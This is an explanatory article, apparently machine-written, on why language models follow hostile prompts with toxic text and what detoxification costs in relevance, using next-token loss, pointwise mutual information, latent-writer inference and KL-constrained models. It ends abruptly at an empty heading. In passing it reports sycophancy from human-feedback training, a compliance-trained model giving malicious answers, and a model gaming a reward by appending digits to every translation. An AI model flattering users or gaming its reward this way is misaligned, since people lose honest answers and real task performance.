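# Following a Prompt Versus Avoiding Toxic Output in Generative Models

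## The conflict between following a prompt and avoiding toxic text

A generative language model is a computer program that produces text by extending the text a user gives it. Developers train the model so that its output fits this input, and they usually also want the output to be free of insults, slurs and threats. When the input is itself hostile, the two aims can pull in different directions. Take the sentence beginning "Our new manager is so useless that" and three ways of finishing it:

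- "even a trained monkey would do the job better, the idiot."
- "the team has asked head office for a meeting about the missed deadlines."
- "the museum opens at nine on Sundays and entry is free."

The monkey ending fits the opening but insults the manager. The deadlines ending fits and is civil. The museum ending is civil but has nothing to do with the manager. Most designers would want the deadlines ending, but rewarding a close fit favours the monkey ending, which matches the opening in tone as well as subject. Penalising insults favours any civil text, including the museum ending.

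The two aims are compatible in principle, since the deadlines ending satisfies both. In practice, it matters how probable such endings are and how much relevance a method loses when it suppresses the insulting ones. Relevance here means how well the added text fits the subject and meaning of the opening, not whether it matches the opening's rudeness.

### How a model continues a prompt

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly coincide with words, but a 12-word German sentence in the textbook becomes 27 tokens. The prompt, also called the context or the input, is the text the model receives, and the continuation is the text it produces after the prompt.

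Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the textbook's example the prompt is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose the draw yields "all". The program adds "all" to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and now "the" has a probability of 0.77. The chance of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a prompt x and a continuation y of n tokens, the same multiplication gives

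P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the bar reads "given". Every factor contains x, so the prompt bears on each token of the continuation, including the last. The tokens already drawn bear on it as well, and an insult early in a continuation becomes part of the context for everything after it. Because each step is a random draw, the same prompt can lead to the deadlines ending on one run and to the monkey ending on the next.

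The probabilities come from pretraining. The model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. The result is a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions or match anyone's preferences.

Developers turn a base model into a chat assistant in stages. In instruction tuning, they train it on many questions and commands, each with a suitable response. In preference alignment, they supply an instruction with two responses, one that people or another model chose and one that they rejected, and train the model towards the chosen one. Jurafsky and Martin list another stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. An assistant also has a system prompt, a standing instruction about its role that Jurafsky and Martin describe as silently placed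 before the user's text.

An assistant still produces text one token at a time, but its extra training changes which tokens are probable. A base model that receives the line about the manager will most likely finish the sentence, whereas an assistant is more likely to reply to the person who typed it, perhaps asking what went wrong. Much of the research on toxic continuations used base models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Those results may not apply to assistants, which are the products most people encounter in 2026.

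### How researchers score toxicity, fluency and relevance

Most of this research defines toxicity using the Perspective API, an automatic scoring service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive people out of the conversation. The service also scores narrower attributes, including insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call the API the de facto standard for measuring toxicity and count 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. The service's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

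The Perspective score runs from 0 to 1. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), a study of social media, gives the usual interpretation, that 7 out of 10 people would perceive a comment with a score of 0.7 as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in ordinary discussion. In any case, researchers mostly need a cut-off, and they commonly use 0.5.

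Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts* (RTP), used that cut-off and set out the two standard metrics of a model's toxicity. They collected about 100,000 English sentences from web pages and cut each in half to use the first half as a prompt. The resulting test set contains about 22,000 toxic prompts, meaning those that score at least 0.5. They had each model write 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens each, and scored them all.

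Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. For example, suppose one prompt has continuations that score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and another has continuations that score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The expected maximum toxicity is 0.6, the average of 0.8 and 0.4. The toxicity probability is 50%, because only the first prompt has a continuation that scores at least 0.5.

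Both metrics describe something close to a model's worst behaviour. If each continuation had a 5% chance of being toxic, 25 independent tries would produce at least one toxic continuation for about 72% of prompts (1 − 0.95²⁵). A model can therefore have a high toxicity probability even if its typical continuation is not toxic.

A program that printed the museum sentence after every prompt would get a perfect score if it were judged on toxicity alone. Researchers therefore also measure quality, most commonly with perplexity, which expresses how unlikely a text is according to a language model. To calculate it for a text of N tokens, they divide one by the probability that the model assigns to the text, then take the Nth root of the result to adjust for length.

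Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a language of three words, "red", "blue" and "green". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on the text "red red red red blue", which matches the three equally likely choices at each step. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each assigns the text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, and its perplexity falls to about 1.89. Detoxification researchers usually treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency.

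A response can be relevant without being fluent. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for advice on growing tomatoes answered with "Tomatoes need sun water good grow." The museum ending, by contrast, is fluent but irrelevant to its prompt, and a perplexity computed without the prompt would not reveal the irrelevance.

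Researchers approximate a continuation's relevance by its semantic similarity to the prompt. They convert both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning so that texts with related meanings lie close together. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at a right angle and have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same. The deadlines ending should score well above the museum ending.

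### The dilemma

Tang, Zhou and colleagues wrote in *Detoxify Language Model Step-by-Step* (2023) that language models tend to follow a toxic prompt, while detoxification methods work in the opposite direction. In a 2024 revision, they wrote that the goal of a language model is to produce text that matches the context, but current detoxification methods put safety first, "even at the expense of semantic consistency with the context". According to them, constraining the output can leave text that is safe but unreadable, while further training on non-toxic text keeps the output coherent but removes less of the toxicity. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still describes the same tension, noting that aggressive controls can harm fluency or meaning, while cautious ones can leave subtle toxicity.

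Detoxification is one case of controllable text generation, which covers methods for giving a model's text a chosen property or keeping out an unwanted one. Liang and colleagues write the task as sampling each token from p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎, C), where x₍<ᵢ₎ is all the tokens so far and C is the condition, here "not toxic". They say these methods must both satisfy the condition and keep the text fluent, helpful and varied.

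They also describe an ideal case in which both demands are easy to meet. Each text is a point in a space of meanings, and attributes such as sentiment and safety lie along separate dimensions. Controlling one attribute then means moving the point along that dimension without changing the others.

If toxicity and subject matter could really be separated like this, there would be no inherent conflict, and any loss of relevance would come from a clumsy method. The opening about the manager suggests why they might not be separable. The word "useless" is an insult, but it also conveys the subject, a complaint about bad work, so a method that steers away from whatever resembles an insult may steer away from complaints too. A better method can remove toxicity without reducing relevance only as far as the two can be separated. Beyond that point, any method that reduces toxicity will also make the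 text less relevant to the prompt.

The same difficulty arises with other unwanted properties. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model trained on many sentences like "The professor said that he" may associate professors only with male pronouns. For such a model, the biased continuation is also the best fit for the prompt. Similarly, when a programmer asks a model to extend a file full of careless errors, more careless code matches the file, but the programmer needs correct code.

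### Where a designer can intervene

A designer can act on the output while the model generates it, on the training, on the prompt, or on the task itself.

Methods that act on the output leave the model unchanged and alter the token probabilities before each draw. The simplest is a word filter, such as the one Gehman and colleagues built, which sets the probability of every word on a list of profanity and slurs to zero. A filter of this kind could block "idiot" in the monkey ending, but it would let the comparison with a trained monkey through. Methods that act on the training change the model's internal numbers, for example by continuing its pretraining on text with low toxicity scores, so that insults become less probable. Gehman and colleagues sort the methods they tested into these two groups, and Liang and colleagues similarly distinguish methods for the training stage from methods for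 the inference stage, when the model is in use.

A designer can remove the hostility from a prompt by rewriting it before the model sees it. "Our new manager is so useless that" might become "Our new manager is so new to the job that", and a continuation that fits this opening is less likely to be rude. Tang and colleagues propose a method of this kind. It lets the model produce civil text that fits its prompt, but the model is now continuing a sentence that the user did not write, and a careless rewrite can change the subject.

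Changing the task means having the model reply to the message instead of continuing it. Liang and colleagues use the input "His child is really stupid." The reply "I can't answer" is harmless but unhelpful. The reply they prefer objects to the remark, observes that everyone has things to improve and offers to look for a solution. When the task is to reply, a text is relevant if it addresses what the person said, and a civil text can do that fully.

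Several kinds of evidence help show how serious the conflict is, each with different limits. The training objective and elementary probability theory explain why a base model follows a hostile prompt, and they set a minimum on how much a civil model must differ from the base model. Measurements on RTP and similar sets show that toxic prompts draw more toxic continuations, but this correlation doesn't show whether a relevant continuation had to be toxic. Any faults in the toxicity scores also affect these measurements, so the evidence includes comparisons of the scores with human judgement. Experiments that alter the output, the training or the prompt come closest to showing cause and effect, but a loss of relevance in one of them may be due to the particular method. Tests of chat assistants show how much of the problem remains when the model is free to reply.

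## Why training on next-word prediction rewards following a toxic prompt

The loss, which measures how well a model predicts text in pretraining, scores an insult like any other word. If sentences that start out hostile tend to stay hostile in the training text, a model lowers its loss by predicting hostile continuations.

### The training loss

At each position in a training text, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. For a text of n tokens,

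loss = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. After "so long and thanks for", the loss is 0.82 nats if the next word is "all" (probability 0.44) and 2.53 nats if it is "that" (probability 0.08).

Nothing in the formula depends on what a token means. Suppose a training text continues with the word "idiot", and the model gave that word a probability of 0.01. The loss at that position is 4.61 nats, the same as for "meeting" at that probability. Training then makes "idiot" more probable in that context.

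The best a model can do is to match the data. Let q(x | c) be the share of cases in which token x follows context c in the training text. The average loss in that context is H(q) + KL(q ‖ p), where

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x | c) × log [q(x | c) / p(x | c)]

H(q) is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The KL divergence measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those in the data, and it is zero only when the two agree. The loss therefore reaches its minimum only if the model matches the data in every context. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this fact.

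Real base models come fairly close to this ideal in ordinary conversation. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had models write the next message in Reddit threads and in two collections of chatbot conversations. They compared the results with messages people had written, using MAUVE, a score that is near 1 when two sets of texts are statistically alike. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and instruction-tuned versions scored well below that.

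The loss rewards toxicity only where the training text contains it. A model that predicts more insults after a hostile opening than the training text contains has a higher loss than necessary, as does a model that predicts fewer. If calm replies usually followed hostile openings in the data, the same loss would train a model to predict calm replies.

### The part of the reward that depends on the prompt

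Adding up the log probabilities of a continuation's tokens gives log p(y | x), where x is the prompt and y the continuation. This quantity splits into two terms:

log p(y | x) = log p(y) + log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

In log p(y | x) = log p(y) + PMI(x; y), the first term measures how common the continuation y is regardless of the prompt x. The second is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of x and y, which is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance and negative if they do so less often. Since a higher log p(y | x) means a lower loss, the PMI term rewards continuations that are relevant to the prompt.

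Some invented probabilities for the three endings to "Our new manager is so useless that" show how the terms interact:

| Ending | Probability without the prompt | Probability after the prompt | PMI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained monkey | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 |
| Missed deadlines | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁶ | 11.5 |
| Museum hours | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | −6.9 |

The museum ending is the most common sentence of the three, but the prompt makes it a thousand times less probable. The other two are equally probable after the prompt, but the prompt raises the probability of the monkey ending more, because that sentence is rarer overall.

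PMI is broader than relevance in the sense of subject and meaning. It counts anything in the prompt that helps to predict the continuation, including spelling, dialect and tone. If s is the subject of the continuation and t its tone, the PMI of the prompt with both of them is

log [p(s | x) / p(s)] + log [p(t | x, s) / p(t | s)]

The first part rewards staying on the subject, and the second rewards matching the tone that usually follows such a prompt once the subject is fixed. Suppose 20% of remarks about managers are insulting, but 50% of those that follow this prompt are. An insulting ending then gains log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92 nats, from the second part, while a civil ending loses 0.47 nats.

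When a prompt's tone helps predict the next words beyond what its subject already reveals, next-token training rewards a model for following both, with no way to keep the reward for subject and drop the reward for tone. If the tone added no information, the reward for following it would be zero, and a model could stay on the subject without picking up the hostility.

The average of PMI over all text is mutual information, the amount by which seeing the prompt reduces the loss. Riechers and colleagues derive a related result for text whose statistics stay the same throughout. A model has a higher loss on early tokens, when it has little context, and the total excess equals the mutual information between the text so far and the text to come. Any link between the tone of a text's beginning and ending contributes to this mutual information, so training pushes the model to use it.

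### Inferring what kind of writer produced the prompt

A model may use tone to infer, in effect, what sort of person wrote the prompt, and then continue as that person would. The writer's character is a latent variable, which shapes the text without appearing in it.

The mathematics comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to explain why a model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", for instance, GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In their account, each training document has a hidden concept z, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. Good prediction requires an estimate of z from the text so far:

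p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) × p(z | x), summed over all z

They proved that, under certain assumptions, the prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows. Their experiments used small models and artificial text, and the concepts in them were more like topics or formats than personalities.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, treated the hidden variable as a writer with beliefs, desires and intentions. Andreas generated a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles by three kinds of author. One kind believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed both. A small network learned to predict the articles without author labels. A simple classifier could still identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for one type, the network produced that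 type's statements 89% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to hostile writers. Suppose that 5% of writers are hostile and that a hostile writer produces an opening like the one about the manager with probability 0.05, compared with 0.001 for a civil writer. Hostile writers using this opening then account for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of all texts, and civil writers for 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095. Given the opening, the probability that the writer is hostile is 0.0025/0.00345, or about 0.72.

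Now suppose that hostile writers continue toxically 60% of the time and civil writers 2% of the time. Before the opening is known, the chance of a toxic continuation is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.049. Afterwards it is 0.72 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.02, or about 0.44. A model that ignored the opening and stayed at 0.049 would have an average extra loss on such prompts of

0.44 × log(0.44/0.049) + 0.56 × log(0.56/0.951) ≈ 0.67 nats

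That amounts to giving the true outcome about half the probability it could have had. The best predictor still assigns a civil continuation a probability above one half, because more than a quarter of these writers are civil and the hostile ones do not always write toxic text.

The estimate changes as the model generates text, because its own output becomes part of the context. If the first sentence is toxic, the probability of a hostile writer rises from 0.72 to 0.99, and the chance that the next sentence is toxic rises to 0.59, compared with 0.32 if the first sentence is civil. One toxic sentence sampled by chance can therefore make the rest of the continuation more likely to be toxic.

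All these figures depend on the assumptions. If civil writers produced such openings ten times as often, with probability 0.01, the chance of a toxic continuation would be only 0.14, and ignoring the opening would add 0.06 nats to the loss. Probability theory implies that a good predictor follows whatever link the data contain. Only measurement can show whether web text pairs toxic beginnings with toxic endings, since people also follow an insult with an apology, a rebuttal or a remark about whoever said it. Measurement is also needed to show how strongly a real model, which only approximates its data, has learned the link. Tang and colleagues, for example, found that the toxicity of a model's output rises with the toxicity of its prompt.

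### Tests of the latent-author account

Chess is a good test because players have ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small models to predict the next character in records of 16 million online games. The training text omitted the ratings, but a classifier using the larger model's internal activity still distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same network with random weights.

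Karvonen then had the larger model play from positions that began with 20 random moves. Its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish was 16.7%, compared with 69.6% from the normal starting position. Adding a "skill vector", the difference between the model's average activity in strong and weak players' games, raised the rate to 43.2%, so the model could evidently play such positions better than it did. Karvonen suggests that random moves look like bad players' moves, so the model predicted more bad moves. The win rate stayed well below normal even with the vector, so unfamiliar or unfavourable positions may account for some of the drop.

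The closest early evidence for tone is a 2017 experiment by Radford and others, which Andreas recounts. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The activity of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network generated.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for hostility in OLMo-3-7B, a modern base model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average internal activity when its text shows a trait and when its text shows the opposite. Vectors for "evil" and "impolite" emerged within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding them during generation made the output more evil or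 more rude. Next-token prediction alone had therefore produced a usable representation of rudeness. However, the researchers obtained the vectors by giving the model explicit descriptions of a character, such as a man named Alex who intends to cause harm, which are a much stronger cue than a single rude sentence.

Even one sentence can reveal a good deal about its writer, though. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested how well the model Qwen 3 32B could imitate 50 bloggers. Giving the model a post's actual first sentence, instead of the usual neutral summary, raised the baseline rate of same-author matches by 28 percentage points. The test concerned writing style in general, not hostility.

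There is also evidence against the strict version of the theory. A predictor that applied Bayes' rule exactly would have the martingale property, which means that its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after the next observation. The worked example has this property, since 0.44 × 0.59 + 0.56 × 0.32 is about 0.44. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models violate it and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Andreas had claimed only that models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of a writer. The experiments support that weaker claim, which is enough to explain why a hostile prompt would shift the output but not to predict by how much.

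### Copying from the prompt

A model can also repeat the prompt's hostility without estimating what the writer is like. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes network components called induction heads. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the context, these heads make B more probable when A appears again. If a prompt mentions "that clown Harris" and later ends with "so I told that", an induction head raises the probability of "clown".

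Models can copy meaning without copying the exact words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found another type of head, which copies whole words and their meanings. When they disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. A model might therefore repeat an insult from the prompt as a synonym, which a word filter could miss.

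The loss rewards copying for the same reason it rewards guessing the writer. Riechers and colleagues give the example of training text that mixes books about Mr. Dursley with books about Mr. Wonka. After "Mr.", the best prediction is the name that appeared earlier, because it reveals which book the text comes from. So copying a word can be a simple way to identify the source.

The two mechanisms predict different kinds of toxic text. Copying explains why insults from the prompt reappear, even when a civil writer was only quoting them. It does not explain a new insult, or a threat that follows a merely contemptuous prompt. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google language model, reported that the toxicity of continuations closely followed that of prompts and linked this to models repeating phrases from the prompt. An overall toxicity score cannot distinguish repeated phrases from new hostility.

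### Buggy code as a parallel

Buggy code is a useful comparison because tests can check whether code works, so nobody has to judge tone. The training loss has no term for correctness, just as it has none for toxicity. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, reported that the model wrote buggier code after a prompt containing subtle bugs than after a high-quality prompt, even when instructed to write correct code.

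According to the paper, confusion caused by the buggy prompts is unlikely to be a large factor, since the training data from GitHub contained plenty of poor code and the bugs were of common kinds, such as single-character typos. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that the gap between results on buggy and clean prompts grew with model size, although larger models wrote more correct code overall. That pattern fits imitation, because a better predictor should better capture the tendency of careless code to be followed by more careless code.

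*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave models partly written programs, with and without a likely bug, and measured how often a single attempt passed all the tests. On one benchmark, the rate fell from 41–55% without the bug to 0.5–3% with it. But in 90% of the cases examined, the models' common completions were the same whether or not the bug was there. The program then failed because the model had not worked around the bug, rather than because it had begun to imitate a careless programmer, so the drop in the pass rate is weak evidence about imitation.

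Model output also follows the training data less closely than the theory suggests. According to *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), code models tended to reproduce bugs rather than fixes, even though their training data contained more fixes than bugs overall. Whether they had seen a particular bug or its fix in training had a limited effect on which one they reproduced.

### What instruction and preference training change

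An assistant has been through further training, which could remove or redirect the reward for following the input. Instruction tuning keeps the same kind of loss but applies it to chosen responses. If the training examples answer an angry message with a calm, useful reply, the model lowers its loss by responding to the message's subject and the user's need while ignoring the tone. The PMI term remains, so an irrelevant reply still has a high loss.

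Preference alignment uses comparisons between responses, which can separate subject from tone more directly. A rater who sees an insulting reply and a civil one, both on the prompt's subject, can choose the civil one. The same rater will probably also prefer a civil reply on that subject to a civil reply about something unrelated, such as museum hours. Raters reward responsiveness and can reward it too much. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) notes that training on human feedback can make models more sycophantic, which is another way of following the user.

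How much civility such training adds depends on what developers reward. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed examples of refusals from its later training and rewarded it for answering every query. The model gave malicious or unethical answers to 7% of the researchers' test questions, in a few narrow areas such as advice to a vulnerable user. Rewarding compliance had not made it broadly malicious, but most of the test questions were not hostile in tone.

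Kang and colleagues describe the change in terms of the latent writer, whose personality a base model estimates from the context. After instruction tuning, the personality is largely independent of the context, and only things like goals still vary with it. They also found that instruction-tuned models can respond too readily to cues in the prompt. In one test, the models played a traveller with a private list of preferences. When the other speaker only asked how they were, a base model and a human both replied briefly, while an instruction-tuned model immediately brought up outdoor seating and COVID precautions. Instruction-tuned models averaged between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people.

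In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) similarly argue that a base model can simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still treats it as a hypothesis that pretraining teaches models to simulate personas.

The OLMo-3 results suggest that the other characters remain available. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that instruction tuning weakened only the "impolite" vector's effect, while the effects of "evil" and "sycophantic" fell after preference alignment. Yet vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. The researchers added the vectors by hand, so this alone doesn't show that a user's words could have the same effect.

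In Anthropic's experiments, system prompts that encouraged an evil character to varying degrees activated the "evil" vector before the assistant began its response, and the strength of that activation predicted how evil the response would be. But those prompts asked for the trait, which an ordinary rude message does not. The combined evidence favours the view that training has redirected an assistant's tendency to follow its input rather than removed it, by weakening the link between the tone of a message and the tone of the reply.

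## What a ban on toxic output costs in probability and in relevance

A model that predicts its training text well will often continue a hostile prompt with hostile text. Suppose a designer wants to rule out toxic continuations while changing the model as little as possible. The designer can use probability theory to identify the model that meets this requirement, but even that model's output can be less relevant to the prompt than the original's.

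### The closest model that is never toxic

Let b(y) be 1 if a continuation y is non-toxic and 0 if it is toxic. The ideal detoxified model is the original model conditioned on its output being non-toxic:

p*(y | x) = p(y | x) × b(y) / Z(x)

Z(x), the non-toxic mass, is the probability that the original model gives prompt x a non-toxic continuation. The formula removes every toxic continuation and divides the remaining probabilities by Z(x) so that they add up to 1 again. This preserves the ratios between the probabilities of non-toxic continuations. In the invented figures for the opening about the manager, the deadlines ending is a million times as probable as the museum ending both before and after the ban.

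Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, call p* the gold model, because no other model that always satisfies the constraint is closer to the original. They measure closeness by KL divergence. For every continuation that survives the ban, p* is 1/Z(x) times as large as p, so

KL(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(y | x) × ln [p*(y | x) / p(y | x)] = −ln Z(x)

Any other model q that never produces toxic text has KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p*) − ln Z(x). Since a KL divergence is never negative, q cannot be closer to the original than p* is.

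The simplest way to sample from p* is rejection sampling, in which a program generates continuations until one is not toxic. Each try succeeds with probability Z(x), so the average number of tries is 1/Z(x).

| Non-toxic mass Z(x) | Cost of the ban, −ln Z(x) (nats) | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.8 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 10 |

The first two rows match the earlier example of hostile and civil writers, where a continuation had a 95% chance of being civil without the hostile opening and a 56% chance with it. Measured by the negative logarithm of that chance, the ban changes the output distribution about eleven times as much with the opening. Even then, a program that resampled until it got a civil continuation would need fewer than two tries on average. Civil continuations are rare only in the third row.

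Blocking insults as they come up does not produce p*. Suppose a sentence continues with "he" or "they", each with probability 0.5, and an insult follows "he" 90% of the time and "they" 10% of the time. Half of all continuations are then civil, and 90% of those begin with "they", so "they" has probability 0.9 under p*. A filter that removes an insult only when it is about to appear still leaves "he" with probability 0.5, and after "he" the model must use a civil phrase that was originally unlikely. The filter's output diverges from the original distribution by 1.20 nats, compared with 0.69 for p*.

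Kim and colleagues proved that if P ≠ NP, a standard conjecture in computer science, some combinations of model and constraint have no efficient token-by-token model that matches p*. Fine-tuning alone cannot enforce a strict ban either, because it never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero. They therefore trained a model to approximate p* and applied rejection sampling to its output. One of their test tasks was to write positive endings for stories with negative openings, which resembles continuing a hostile prompt civilly.

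### Why the cost differs between prompts

Z depends on the prompt, so a ban changes the model's output distribution more for some prompts than for others. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) defines a separate ideal distribution, with its own Z, for each input. In one experiment, the goal was for the language model T5 to write numbers as digits when translating from English into French, so that "two" became "2" instead of "deux". At first, only 0.6% of its translations did so. An average Z of 0.006 implies that the change, measured as −log Z, averages at least 5.1 nats, and that getting one such translation of a sentence takes at least 167 tries on average.

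Their training method estimates Z separately for each sentence. It raised the share to about 70% with almost no loss of translation quality, and it clearly outperformed a version that treated Z as a constant. When reinforcement learning rewarded only the constraint, the model learned to satisfy it by appending all the digits to the end of every translation, and translation quality collapsed.

Averaging −ln Z over prompts can hide which prompts contribute most. If nine prompts in ten have a Z of 0.95 and the tenth has a Z of 0.10, the average is only 0.28 nats, but the tenth prompt accounts for 83% of the total.

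### Softer bans and control strength

Developers often discourage toxic text without forbidding it. In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, a common method of preference alignment, they give each continuation a reward r(y) and train the model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The number β sets the price of moving away from the original. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the best possible model under this objective is

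p(y | x) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is again whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is the same as for the ban, except that exp(r/β) replaces the yes-or-no factor b. If the reward is 0 for civil text and −1 for toxic text, a β of 1 multiplies the weight of toxic text by 0.37, and a β of one third multiplies it by 0.05. As β approaches zero the weight vanishes and the result is the hard ban. Control strength, the setting that fixes how hard a method pushes, therefore corresponds to 1/β.

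Without the KL penalty, a reward for civility alone would not tie the model to its prompt, and a model that always printed the museum ending would be optimal. With the KL term, that model would incur a large penalty, because the museum ending had a probability of only 10⁻¹² after the prompt. Always printing it gives a divergence of 27.6 nats, compared with 0.58 for exact conditioning.

The same trade-off exists when a designer leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its token probabilities during generation. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) multiply each token's probability by exp(λV), where V is the expected reward of the finished response if the original model continues from that token. At λ = 0 the output is the original model's. A larger λ increases the reward but moves the output further from the original model's, so λ corresponds to 1/β.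 One possible reward they suggest is the logarithm of the probability that a response is safe. With that reward and a β of 1, the formula for whole continuations becomes p(y | x) × P(safe | x, y) / Z(x), which is the conditioning formula with a graded judgement in place of b. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) treats alignment in general as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people want.

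### When a ban costs relevance

The divergence −ln Z(x) measures how much the probabilities change, not whether the text stays on the subject. A toy case separates the two. Suppose a toxic prompt has four kinds of continuation, with these probabilities:

| | On the subject | Off the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Civil | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The original model stays on the subject 70% of the time. A ban removes the top row and leaves a Z of 0.45, so the on-subject share falls to 0.20/0.45, or 44%. This is a drop of more than a third, even though the ideal model diverges from the original as little as the ban allows, by 0.80 nats.

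The size of the loss follows a simple rule. The on-subject share changes by

(1 − Z) × (on-subject share of civil text − on-subject share of toxic text)

In the toy case, the change in relevance is 0.55 × (0.44 − 0.91), a drop of 26 percentage points. A ban reduces relevance only if toxic continuations are common and more relevant than civil ones.

Suppose a neutral prompt gives toxic text a probability of 0.03 on the subject and 0.02 off it, and civil text 0.67 on the subject and 0.28 off it. The ban causes a loss of 0.05 nats and raises the on-subject share from 70% to 70.5%. Even for a very toxic prompt, the ban need not reduce relevance. If 70% of both the toxic and the civil continuations were on the subject and the total probability of civil text, Z, were 0.45, the loss would be 0.80 nats, but the on-subject share would stay at 70%.

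A designer can also ask for relevance. Requiring text that is both civil and on the subject leaves only the cell with probability 0.20, which gives a divergence of −ln 0.20 = 1.61 nats and takes five tries on average. A less demanding target is civil text that stays on the subject 70% of the time, as often as the original did. The smallest divergence that achieves this is 0.93 nats, only 0.13 more than the ban alone. In this example, most of the lost relevance can therefore be recovered with little added divergence, provided the method has some measure of relevance to optimize.

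Softer control reduces both the toxicity and the relevance by degrees. With a reward of −1 for toxic text, the toy prompt gives:

| Control strength 1/β | Toxic share | On-subject share | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 70% | 0 |
| 1 | 31% | 59% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 6% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Hard ban | 0% | 44% | 0.80 |

In these examples, the conflict between following the prompt and avoiding toxic output is statistical. Civil, relevant text exists, but the original model gives it too little probability, and removing toxic text does not make it more likely relative to civil text about something else. The conflict would be logical only if no civil text were relevant, as might happen when a user asks for an insult and only an insult would count as relevant.

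### Putting a weight on the prompt

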